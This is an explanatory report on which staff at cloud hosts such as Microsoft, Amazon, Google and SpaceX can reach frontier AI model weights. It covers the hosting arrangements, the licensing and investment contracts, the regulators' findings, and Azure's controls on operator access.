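# Cloud host staff and access to frontier AI model weights at Microsoft, Amazon and other hosts

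## What does a cloud company hold when it runs another company's AI model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that train leading AI models run them largely on other companies' computers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a growing number of smaller firms own the data centres and install and maintain the machines. Some of these firms also own shares in the companies whose models they run, sell those models to their own customers, and train competing models. Their employees and contractors, from technicians who replace failed disks to the executives who run the cloud business, work close to some of the world's most valuable software but don't work for the company that made it.

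Using a model this way involves three parties. The developer is the company that trained the model, the host is the company whose data centres store and run it, and the customer sends it questions or documents and pays for the answers. According to Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper with Anthropic on protecting models in the cloud, the developer wants to hide the model's design and weights, the customer wants to hide its data, and the host wants to assure both that it cannot see what they are hiding, even though its machines do the computing.

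The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of weights or more, and a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer converts the customer's text into numbers and multiplies them through successive layers of weights to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the computer uses the weights again for each fragment, they have to stay in fast memory next to the processor for as long as the service is open.

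Model weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

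### Why the weights matter more than an account

A customer with an account sends text to the model and gets text back, but never receives the weights. The developer or the host can log a request, refuse it, slow the customer down or close the account. Many of the safeguards on a powerful model act on this exchange and are outside the weights. Classifiers, for instance, are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as a request for help with a biological weapon.

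*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's launch post of November 2026, describes the company's two newest models as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a manual for customers who use Claude through Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, Anthropic nevertheless lists them as separate products. It tells Mythos customers to log in through Microsoft's identity system, whereas other customers can use a simple key. Anthropic also keeps the scores from its safety classifiers on its own systems, even when the model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Somebody who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's weights, but would not have any of the classifiers.

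Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so it gives little protection against someone who holds them. Researchers have shown many times, using openly released models, that a small amount of extra training removes most refusals. The developer also cannot recall a copy or see what its holder asks it.

To use a stolen copy, the holder needs code that fits the model's design and enough hardware to run it. Two terabytes of weights would fill about seven accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 288 gigabytes of memory each. A well-funded criminal group could rent that hardware, and a government could easily afford it. A stolen copy also becomes outdated, because the thief gets only the version available at the time of the theft. Anthropic's list of models at Microsoft already includes Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

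### From the developer's storage to the customer's answer

When a developer has finished a model and wants a host to run it, the weights are files in the developer's storage. Encryption protects them there, because they can't be read without the key, which a careful developer keeps in a separate system. But that storage may already be in a host's building. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* states that the company trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Amazon makes its Trainium chips for its own cloud, and Google has long done the same with most of its TPUs, so Claude's weights may well be created on a host's machines, where they are readable in memory throughout training.

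Next, the developer copies the files to the storage from which the host's servers will load them. The files are encrypted in transit and on disk, so a technician who stole a disk could not use its contents without the key. Security at this stage therefore depends on who can get the key. If the developer's own software fetches it, host staff may have no ordinary way to obtain it, but if the host's software fetches it, the host's systems routinely handle the key.

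When the service starts, a server fetches the files and the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its accelerators. The weights must then be readable, at least to the chip, because accelerators work on unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. A popular model is held in this readable state on a great many servers at once. When a customer sends a question, the accelerators compute the answer and the server returns it over an encrypted connection, while the weights stay in the accelerators' memory.

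A chip can use a model's weights without the people who run the chip being able to read them. Confidential computing runs software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware stating which software is running there. Irregular notes that the weights are still unencrypted when used inside this area, so all the protection comes from the barrier around them.

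### Four kinds of access

A sentence like "Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models" can mean four quite different things.

A cloud company can hold a licence to the model, a right that belongs to the company rather than its individual employees. Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, covering models and products through 2032, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. A Microsoft lawyer who negotiates over that licence could invoke it on the company's behalf without having a login on any server that stores the weights or ever entering a data centre.

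Authorised access, by contrast, belongs to a person who has been given permission that the computer system accepts. For example, a developer might let an engineer at a chip company load its model weights onto a new accelerator and tune the software. The engineer properly opens the files every day, but the engineer's employer has no right to use the model for itself, and the engineer cannot change anyone's permissions or enter the building where the machines are kept.

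Administrative control is power over the software on the machines. A system administrator at a host, working remotely, may be able to install programs, reset accounts and move a running service from one server to another. The system's design determines whether an administrator who has no permission to look at model weights could do so anyway. Security engineers use the term "operator access" for the ability of the people who run a computer system to see or copy what is on it.

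People who work in a data centre can also physically reach the hardware. Anthropic has begun to lease data centres for its own use under the name Anthropic Direct, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the prospectus that outside partners will secure the buildings and the power and manage the sites. A technician at one of those partners could open a cabinet and pull out a disk or an accelerator without a password, permission or a licence. The technician could not read the data on an encrypted disk, and tapping the memory of a running machine takes special equipment and considerable skill.

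These differences matter when a company makes a promise, because a host can truthfully say that none of its staff have authorised access to a model even when many of them have administrative control of the machines it runs on. A company with a broad licence may also keep the weights from nearly all its employees.

### Two kinds of hosting

How much administrative control a host has depends on the service it provides. Sometimes the developer rents machines and runs the model itself, and sometimes the host runs the model as its own service. *Build AI agents that scale*, a guide for start-ups from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes the two by who operates the "inference stack", the software that loads the weights, takes in requests and sends back answers.

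Amazon offers Claude both ways, through two products that use separate pools of machines. On Bedrock, its service for using AI models from Anthropic and others, AWS operates the stack, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS also handles customers' data, sets usage limits and decides when new features arrive. With the product also called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does all of that, while AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill.

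Claude Platform on AWS also runs on AWS infrastructure, although Anthropic may also process requests elsewhere for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026. AWS describes the data in this product as outside the "AWS security boundary". For the newer workspaces, at least, that boundary must divide responsibility rather than hardware, since the machines on both sides are Amazon's.

In a host-run service, the host's engineers administer the software that handles the weights. On rented machines, the developer's engineers administer that software, and the host's staff look after what lies beneath it: the hardware, the network, the building and usually the program that divides a physical server among customers. Renting out machines therefore puts host staff further from the weights but does not fully separate them from the weights.

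The labels for Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue, can be confusing. Customers choose between Claude "hosted on Azure" and Claude "hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that with the Azure option, the intake of requests, the programming interface and the work on the accelerators all run on Azure infrastructure. The weights of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic offers that way, must therefore be in the memory of Microsoft's machines. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come only in the version hosted on Anthropic, though Anthropic says in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aims to offer the same models both ways in time.

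Models labelled "hosted on Anthropic" still run in data centres and on accelerators that cloud providers own, according to Kahn, and $30 billion of the capacity Anthropic has arranged is on Azure. From the label, a customer can tell who runs the service but not whose technicians have physical access to the machines.

### Who hosts whom in December 2026

The list of hosts has grown quickly. Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models until April 2026, when the two companies announced a revised agreement. A day later Amazon began to offer OpenAI models in a preview on Bedrock, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September Amazon had moved a flagship model from preview to full service, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports. Amazon runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock's own inference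 engine and does not require customers to share data with OpenAI, so the service is fully host-run. Amazon is also an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives its investment as $50 billion.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models were also coming to Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, and *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the service was in private preview. Google had already been renting computing power to OpenAI for more than a year. *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) listed OpenAI's other suppliers at the time as Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Oracle's contract is now the largest, according to analysts at Bernstein, who put OpenAI's agreements at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and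 $138 billion with Amazon (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews). Oracle customers can also spend their cloud credits on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI (2026) presented as a way to buy them. The newest supplier is TensorWave, which agreed in November to provide 457 megawatts of capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

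SpaceX hosts Anthropic even though it also owns xAI, a rival developer. In May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA accelerators. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), xAI was to go on using a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. But SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), puts Anthropic's capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", so Anthropic appears to share at least one site with xAI.

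In the table, "rented machines" means the developer runs the model on the host's computers, and "host-run" means the host runs the model as its own service.

| Developer | Host | Kind of hosting | Host invests in developer? | Host competes with developer? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Rented machines; host-run on Azure | Yes, about 27% | Yes | The Next Web |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Rented machines; host-run on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | OpenAI, Amazon, AWS |
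| OpenAI | Google | Rented machines; Model Garden service in private preview in October, operator unconfirmed | No known stake | Yes | OpenAI, Cyprus Mail |
| OpenAI | Oracle, CoreWeave | Rented machines | No known stake | Not with leading models | Cyprus Mail, 杨 |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | Rented machines, agreed November 2026 | No known stake | Not with leading models | Dina |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Rented machines, including Claude Platform on AWS; host-run on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, Forlini |
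| Anthropic | Google | Rented machines; Claude also in Google's catalogue, operator unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, Forlini |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Rented machines; Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, Forlini |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rented machines | No known stake | Yes, through xAI | Anthropic, Axios |

The companies' own pages establish who runs Claude at Amazon and Microsoft, and who runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but the evidence about Google is weaker. Google has offered Claude in its catalogue since 2024, and since October 2026 its customers have also been able to pay for an Anthropic-run version through their Google bill, according to the trade site Digital Matters in *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Selling that version as "Anthropic-run" suggests that Google runs the older one, but the label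 alone is weak evidence.

Cloud hosts also differ in how directly they compete with the AI companies they serve. SpaceX owns a company whose main business is a rival to Claude. Microsoft has backed OpenAI for years but had called it a competitor by 2024, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI teams up with Google Cloud then targets its search throne*. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, by Forlini's account, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could "gain insight" into how Anthropic's business runs and use it to compete. That insight would be business information, such as how much computing Anthropic buys, and losing it would be far less serious than theft of the weights.

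## What do the investment and licensing contracts let hosts do with the models?

A developer can give another company separate rights to run a model, change it or keep a copy of it. A host needs a copy of the weights to run the model as its own service, and it would also need suitable training code to retrain the model without the developer's help.

The investors' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic combine rights to the models with share purchases and orders for computing power. Outsiders know the terms mostly from company announcements, redacted summaries by competition regulators, Anthropic's stock-market filing and courtroom testimony. The announcements are selective, so a right missing from them may still exist.

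### Microsoft's licence before 2025

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies signed a contract to develop and sell technology together. They rewrote it in March 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Under the 2019 contract, only Microsoft could sell new technology from the partnership. The 2021 version let OpenAI sell some of it too. The 2023 version was to run until 2030.

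By then Microsoft's "exclusive" licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) shut out other companies, but OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. OpenAI also kept some IP entirely to itself, including IP related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that equals people across a wide range of intellectual work.

The 2023 contract also required OpenAI to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the CMA removed the details from its published decision to protect commercial secrets. The published text therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI had to hand over weights and training code, which would have given Microsoft its own copy, or only information such as product plans, which Microsoft couldn't run. The CMA also cut the rest of a sentence that begins "Any use of OpenAI's IP", which may have set conditions on how Microsoft handles what it receives.

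Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the company's rights in an interview in November 2023, around the time OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", and the people, computing power and data to do it. The remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft would have needed the weights of the existing models to carry on OpenAI's work, so Nadella's claim suggests that it either had them or could demand them. But he was speaking during a crisis in which Microsoft's customers and shareholders wanted reassurance, and an interview is weaker evidence than a contract.

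### The weights in the October 2025 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's summary (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's rights to "models and products" run through 2032 and now include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, last through 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

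OpenAI put model weights outside research IP, although they come out of research and are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. It also put model architecture (the design that determines how the weights work together), inference code, fine-tuning code for adapting a model with further training, and IP on data-centre hardware and software outside research IP. According to the summary, Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights", which suggests that it already had rights to the weights under the earlier contracts. OpenAI gave no separate end date for these items. Since a model consists of its weights and architecture, the 2032 date presumably applies to both.

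With the weights, architecture and code, Microsoft could run an OpenAI model without OpenAI's help and adapt it to new tasks. Training the next model from scratch would also require methods classed as research IP, such as how to select data and keep a long training run stable. Microsoft has rights to those methods too, but for a shorter time.

The October agreement appears to have given Microsoft rights to OpenAI's unreleased models as well as the ones it sells. Microsoft has rights to research IP until 2030 or the confirmation of AGI, and OpenAI lists models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. Microsoft's rights to these models end sooner than its rights to the models on sale.

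It is unclear whether the weights of internal models count as research IP, because OpenAI classes internal models as research IP in one sentence and excludes weights from research IP in the next. The exclusions open with the words "Beyond that", which seem to set internal models aside before the list begins. Their weights would then be research IP too. This is the more natural reading, since a model consists largely of its weights. If the exclusion does cover internal models, Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of every model through 2032. The two readings differ only after the research rights end, because Microsoft has rights to the weights until then under both.

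The label also depends on what OpenAI intends to do with a model. If OpenAI built a model for its own researchers and decided six months later to sell it, Microsoft's rights to it would then presumably last through 2032.

Microsoft also appears to have the right to build models with OpenAI's IP, because the agreement restricts models made that way. Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, its models are subject to computing thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

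Nothing in OpenAI's summary concerns individual employees. Which Microsoft engineers may open the files depends on the company's internal procedures for Azure.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their October terms still stood and that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property" across OpenAI's models and products. Because the phrase mentions access as well as a licence, it may mean that Microsoft has a right to receive the technology as well as permission to use it, but a press statement is weak evidence for such a fine distinction.

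According to the statement, Microsoft's Azure also remained the only cloud allowed to host stateless APIs for OpenAI's models, including for requests that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. A stateless API keeps no data from one request to the next, so each request must contain everything the model needs. Amazon could have sold such a service in February without running the model, because the requests would have gone to Microsoft's machines.

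That restriction lasted two months. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reported that the companies amended their agreement again on 27 April. Under the terms Microsoft published, it keeps a licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the licence terms in the same words.

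The loss of exclusivity makes little difference to Microsoft's own staff, because Microsoft's right to use a set of weights is just as broad when Amazon has a similar right. The amendment increased the number of companies that can have such a right. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other cloud providers without breaching its contract with Microsoft.

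The April text contains nothing about research IP, internal-only models or weights. An amendment normally leaves other terms in force, so the October terms on these points probably still apply. But the companies published a list of five points rather than the contract, and they could have changed other terms without announcing it.

It is less clear whether the amendment removed the AGI clause entirely. The Next Web reported that it did, but the published terms show only that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The Next Web also described the old clause as requiring Microsoft to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, whereas according to OpenAI's own summary, OpenAI would declare AGI and the independent panel would have to confirm it. If the companies did drop the AGI test everywhere, Microsoft has gained slightly, because its rights to research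 IP and internal models would last through 2030 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

In a February deal, OpenAI took investment from Amazon and, according to The Next Web, added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion order for AWS computing. AWS also became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. AWS can distribute Frontier without running it, and Microsoft and OpenAI said in their joint statement that month that Frontier would stay on Azure.

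Amazon is much more closely involved in Bedrock, where it now runs OpenAI's models on its own inference engine, so its contract must allow it to load the weights onto its servers. That does not imply a right to retrain the models or to study how OpenAI made them, and Amazon's published product descriptions do not show whether it has either right.

### Microsoft employees inside OpenAI

Nadella testified at the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Through its three investments, Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and a right to take part in major decisions affecting how it could sell the technology. It also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

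At that ratio, Microsoft could send 500 people if OpenAI had 5,000 employees. Piedmont Exedra reports how many people Microsoft is entitled to send, but not how many it has sent or when the higher number takes effect. It paraphrases the testimony and doesn't quote the contract, so there may also be conditions on what these employees can see.

The FTC staff collected documents showing a similar arrangement in at least one partnership, which provided for an exchange of employees. These employees could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about IP and technology. In another document, a company was interested in having senior engineers and data scientists work with its partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning and model training. Engineers can do some of that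 work on small test models, but making a particular large model run faster generally requires working with that model.

A Microsoft employee placed at OpenAI could therefore have authorised access to weights through an account that OpenAI issued, without any control over Azure's servers. OpenAI would decide which files the account could open. The employee would remain on Microsoft's payroll and could later return to a team building Microsoft's own models.

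### What Anthropic's investors may do with Claude

Amazon's published rights over Claude are much narrower than Microsoft's over OpenAI's models. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's services. Amazon said publicly that its developers and engineers would use the models through Bedrock. An Amazon engineer adding Claude to a shopping assistant would then send it requests much as an outside customer does, without needing the weights.

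The engineers who run Bedrock are in a different position, because Amazon operates the software that loads the model. Anthropic has committed long-term to offering future generations of its models on Bedrock, so it has to keep supplying new weights for machines that Amazon administers. The commitment allows Anthropic to offer the same models elsewhere.

The published version of the CMA's decision mentions no right for Amazon to obtain Anthropic's training methods or to modify Claude's weights. That is some evidence that Amazon has neither right, since the CMA described the core elements of the deal, but it also deleted several passages, including one item in the list of Amazon's rights. The decision is also old and covers a $4 billion investment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts Amazon's investment at $18 billion and Anthropic's spending commitment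 to AWS at at least $110 billion through April 2036. The companies could have added terms on the models since the decision.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 made some newer contracts public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 documents attached to the filing, which include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, two office leases and agreements on pay and shares. According to Rijo, the documents show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%.

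The filing contains a lot about how Amazon and Google pay Anthropic, but hardly anything about what they may do with its models. Rijo's inventory lists no licence for Claude and no contract for hosting it. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements under a rule that lets companies withhold confidential information if it is not material to investors. The withheld details that Rijo identifies concern money and capacity, such as the price of chips, Google's revenue targets and the amounts of computing capacity that release Amazon's funding.

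Less is known about Google's rights. Google must have permission to offer Claude to its cloud customers, but it could sell access without running the model itself. The CMA also covered this partnership in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) and published its full decision in December 2024.

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so Microsoft can offer the service without a licence to run the weights itself. Microsoft therefore seems to have quite different rights over the two companies' weights in its data centres, with a broad licence to OpenAI's and perhaps only the right to host Claude's. Whether its contract with Anthropic gives it any further rights is unconfirmed.

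### What the FTC found in the companies' documents

The FTC staff saw far more than the public has. In January 2024 the commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents, and it received material until that September. The staff report of January 2025 covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It makes no finding on whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners partly dissented, as the title of the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates.

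To protect trade secrets, the FTC usually did not identify which company had said or done what. A finding about "at least one" cloud company could concern Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and does not necessarily apply to all three.

More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, and in some cases a right to test or sell it. The FTC counted models, training methods and source code as core technology. Its staff also found documents indicating that the cloud companies would get direct access to the newest models' specifications and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, a cloud company listed sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" as a possible joint project. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, so these insights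 could directly help a competitor.

The cloud companies had reasons to want this knowledge. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Another wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop the IP needed for AI products, and that it could learn the "art" of refining such models faster from its partner. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. An internal document at one of the five companies mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

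These findings show that the investors wanted to learn how their partners built models, and that some of the contracts helped them do it. They don't establish that the cloud companies' employees had copies of the weights, since a company can test a model and train on its outputs without seeing them. A host that is trying to build the same kind of product has more to gain from seeing the weights than one that only rents out servers, but it has less reason to steal what a contract already lets it learn.

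The evidence is more than two years old. It predates Microsoft's October 2025 agreement, Amazon's investment in OpenAI and most of its investment in Anthropic.

### Votes and access

Investors can own large stakes in a developer without having a say in how it runs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Class A shares have one vote each, while its Class N shares have none except where the law requires it. The classes otherwise have the same rights, apart from conversion. Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners". That description fits Amazon, whose early investment the CMA described as convertible into non-voting shares. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

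Partners would have trouble taking control of Anthropic even if they had votes. A company owned by the founders was to receive 50.1% of the votes on general matters at the IPO, and an independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board.

These arrangements limit investors' power over Anthropic's decisions but do not directly affect who can reach the weights. Shareholders vote on matters such as the election of directors, and those votes do not give them access to the model files. An Amazon engineer who administers Bedrock has the same control over its servers whether Amazon has Class A shares, Class N shares or no shares. TensorWave's technicians will look after machines for OpenAI although TensorWave has no known stake in OpenAI.

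A host can have extensive rights to a developer's technology but little say in how the developer is run, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal governance rights. It could not appoint a director, and in 2024 it gave up the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, but it got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

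Investment can still lead to access indirectly, because a company offering billions of dollars can ask for a licence in return. Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft did so. The CMA examined Microsoft's funding, supply of computing power, IP rights and place in OpenAI's governance, and concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

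The CMA never decided whether Amazon had such influence over Anthropic. Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, which the CMA thought could contribute to influence. But the CMA had no power to review the deal, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant UK market. A decision on whether Amazon could steer Anthropic's commercial policy would not have told Anthropic's customers which Amazon employees could reach Claude's weights.

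### The terms by partnership

In this table, "not public" means that published accounts of the contract leave the term out or that a regulator deleted it. "Unconfirmed" means that there is too little evidence to tell whether the term exists or whether the companies have published it. The second-to-last column covers only limits in the contracts, and hosts may also restrict their staff through internal rules.

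| Host and developer | Right to run the model | Right to modify it | Right to hold a copy | Contract limits on staff access | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, non-exclusive, through 2032 | Very likely: the rights cover weights and fine-tuning code | Implied by the rights to weights and inference code; exact terms not public | Not public | OpenAI, Microsoft, CMA |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Yes, on Bedrock | Unconfirmed | Implied, because Amazon runs the models on its own engine | Unconfirmed | AWS, The Next Web |
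| Amazon and Anthropic | Yes, on Bedrock; Amazon may also use the models in its own services | Not public | Implied, because Amazon operates Bedrock | Not public | CMA, Anthropic |
| Google and Anthropic | May offer Claude to customers; right to run it unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Digital Matters |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Not needed for Foundry, where Anthropic operates Claude; wider rights unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Anthropic |

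## What can Microsoft staff reach when OpenAI's models run on Azure?

How Azure runs OpenAI's models and what rules Microsoft sets for its staff determine which Microsoft employees can open, copy or change the weights under Microsoft's licence.

### Who administers the weights

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in Foundry as part of a group it calls Azure Direct Models. Microsoft says on its data-privacy page for the group that it hosts these models in its own Azure environment and that they do not interact with any service OpenAI runs, such as ChatGPT. If a bank uses one of OpenAI's models this way, its questions go to Microsoft's machines, and OpenAI does not receive the questions or the answers.

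Microsoft said in a March 2025 post on its security blog that the service has "no runtime connections" to the companies that made the models, so a running model doesn't need to contact OpenAI to work. When an Azure server loads the weights, it probably gets the decryption key from a Microsoft system. Microsoft's engineers administer the software that handles the weights.

The post also rules out any access "to or from the model provider", including OpenAI. Microsoft wrote this for customers who don't want OpenAI to see their documents, but it also means OpenAI cannot use the service to watch what Microsoft's staff do with OpenAI's weights. Microsoft could still send OpenAI reports separately.

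Most of the post is about the danger a malicious model could pose to Azure. Microsoft scans its "highest-visibility" models before release, and one check looks for signs of tampering in a model's layers and tensors (the arrays of numbers that contain the weights). This check needs readable weights, so Microsoft's security tools routinely open the files of at least some models. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's models go through the same scan.

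OpenAI also rents Azure machines to train models and run its own products, where it is the customer and its weights are customer data. In the service that Microsoft runs, the customer is a business such as a bank, and the weights are part of Microsoft's product. This difference affects how far Microsoft's staff controls protect the weights, because Microsoft wrote most of those controls to protect customer data.

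### Technicians and encrypted disks

Microsoft describes its staff's access in a technical overview for customers who worry about how much a cloud operator can see. Microsoft says different teams handle physical operations, such as replacing servers and maintaining the cooling, and logical operations, which means managing the software.

Data-centre technicians may handle disks, but Microsoft encrypts everything on them and doesn't give technicians the keys. Microsoft also encrypts network traffic, "with some exceptions", so a technician working on a cable or switch shouldn't be able to read the traffic. This encryption protects weights as well as prompts, because it applies to whatever is on the disk or cable. It doesn't protect weights in the memory of a running accelerator, which the overview doesn't discuss.

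By default, Microsoft also manages the keys. Customers can manage their own in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key-storage service, and Microsoft says its employees can't directly access those keys. OpenAI could use this option on the machines it rents. In the service Microsoft runs, a bank's key could protect the bank's files but not the model, which the bank shares with other customers.

### No standing access, and temporary approval

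Microsoft's engineers have no standing access to customer content and, by default, no privileged access to the production environment, the live systems that serve customers. The rule on customer content protects prompts, and the rule on the production environment protects both prompts and weights, because the models run on production servers. An ordinary Azure engineer therefore should not be able to log in and copy an OpenAI model, although Microsoft never mentions weights in the overview.

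Microsoft automates most of the work on its live systems. When engineers need access, for example to repair a fault, they request a role that expires after a set time and should include only the permissions the job requires. According to Microsoft's guide to Customer Lockbox, a feature that lets customers approve some of these requests, the approval system checks what the engineer wants to reach, how the engineer has logged in and what permissions are involved. The request "might also include" approval by a Microsoft manager, which suggests that software can grant some requests without a manager's approval.

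Temporary approval also protects prompts and weights, but how well it protects the weights depends on what each role allows. An engineer with permission to restart a server may be unable to read its memory, while one investigating a fault in the inference software might need to. Microsoft says in its overview that what an approved engineer can access depends on the service and how it is set up, but it has not published the roles for its OpenAI service.

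### Secure workstations and logs

Engineers who administer Azure have to work from special computers that Microsoft calls secure admin workstations. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes their locked USB ports and short list of permitted software, which are meant to prevent deliberate or accidental loss of production data. According to an older Microsoft post, all of Azure's infrastructure and security operators must use these workstations.

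These workstations make it harder to steal any kind of file, so they protect both prompts and weights. They are less useful against someone who copies a model from one place in the cloud to another, because the data would never pass through the workstation. Stopping that requires limits on what the engineer's temporary role can do and where the servers can send data.

Microsoft logs every request for temporary access and every approval, and monitors the logs for unusual activity. These logs should cover engineers who work on the servers that contain weights. Some customers can also get "transparency logs", which record when Microsoft's engineers used temporary access to reach the customer's resources. If OpenAI has these logs for the machines it rents, it can see some of what Azure staff do there. The published description mentions no such logs for OpenAI on the service that Microsoft runs,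 where the resources belong to Microsoft and its customers.

If an engineer copies the weights to a machine outside Microsoft, a log entry may identify the culprit but won't get the copy back.

### Customer Lockbox

With Customer Lockbox, a Microsoft engineer who needs direct access to a customer's data must first get the customer's approval. The customer receives an email, reviews the request and the related support ticket, and approves or rejects the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

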